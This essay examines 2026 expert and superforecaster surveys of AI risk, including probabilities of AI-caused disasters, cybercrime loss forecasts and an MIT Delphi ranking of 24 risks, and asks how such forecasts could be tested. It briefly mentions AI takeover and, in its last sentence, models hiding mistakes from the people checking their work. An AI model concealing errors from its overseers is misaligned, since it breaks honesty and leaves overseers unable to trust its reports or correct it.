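People who want to discuss concrete problems can still use probabilities. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert on its panel gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date.

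Experts and superforecasters also thought that, if such an event happened, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, although medians don't multiply exactly. The causes they mentioned most were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, a list that is more useful to an electricity company than a p(doom).

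The death threshold is much lower than the financial one. Even at $10 million a life, 50 deaths come to $500 million, which is 1/200 of the financial threshold. The 62% is therefore probably mostly a forecast of an accident about as deadly as a serious plane crash.

The panel also forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which came to $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Experts' median forecast | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
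|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| If AI progress is rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Anyone can compare these forecasts with the FBI's totals, and the forecasts look rather cautious. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above even the median forecast for rapid AI progress. The experts may expect banks and the police to get better at stopping fraud, or they may be underestimating AI again.

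### Twenty-four kinds of risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for a project at MIT and the University of Queensland. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that each risk might cause over the next five years.

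The experts answered once on the assumption that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming practical, cost-effective precautions. These were their average probabilities of catastrophic harm for some of the most serious risks:

| Risk | No new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
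| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. But a "catastrophic" harm in this survey could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The expert panel's global catastrophe kills more than 800 million people, and a $100 billion loss only just qualifies as a major harm event under the panel's definitions. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, a total surveillance state or a global breakdown of truth and trust would also count as catastrophic in this survey, and experts had to use the highest applicable level when an event caused several types of harm.

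MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is useful for setting priorities because it covers risks separately, along with who should deal with each one. The experts surveyed thought that users and the public were most exposed, while governments and the developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for reducing the risks. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, the most common were weapons and cyberattacks (27%), concentration of power (24%), and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22%). These choices show that specialists, at least, can be concerned about both mass-casualty weapons and online propaganda.

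Saeri and colleagues add that precautions built into a model, such as better alignment or protection against theft, could reduce several risks at once. They did not ask which precautions would work, and they caution that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

### Checking the answers

People can test the 24 estimates together within a few years. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and the other six each have at least a 5% chance, the expected number of catastrophes is at least 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1. This sum is valid even if the risks are linked, though one event might count under two headings, such as dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. If there have been no catastrophes by late 2030, the experts' figures will look too high, but the evidence won't be conclusive, because linked risks can all fail to materialise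 together and governments may have taken precautions.

Some of the categories will be hard to judge. The FBI publishes a total for cybercrime, but no agency officially determines whether a global breakdown of truth has occurred. Even after a deadly power cut, investigators may disagree about whether AI or the operators who relied on it caused the failure.

Harford likes the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of AI models' forecasts because it includes much smaller disasters, starting with the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives. People can observe how often those happen and may learn something about larger risks from the results. If disasters that kill a thousand people turn out to be three times as common as forecast, it would be reasonable to suspect that the forecasts for a million deaths are also too low. The inference gets weaker as the events get larger, since extinction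 would probably differ from a power cut in more than size.

### Before and after self-improvement

Forecasts of concrete harms mostly describe the phase before self-improvement. Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon partly so that experts could draw on trends they could already see, and their survey covers nothing after 2030. Their dangerous capabilities category groups skill at AI development with deception, persuasion and hacking, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% comes from AI that might improve itself.

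The panel's question about 50 deaths runs until 2050, which could include years of self-improvement. But if a faulty control system kills 60 people in 2029, the answer becomes "yes", and the forecast gives no information about the next 21 years. That accident would also count the same as a takeover that kills billions.

A good record on such questions may not carry over to self-improving AI either. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and says the next task is to find out how quickly their accuracy falls on less traditional ones. Even if a forecaster predicted the FBI's total correctly every year until 2031, that would not test any estimate of P(D|R). Questions about the transition would be more relevant, such as what share of an AI company's research its models will complete without close supervision next year, or how often those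 models will hide a mistake from the people checking their work.
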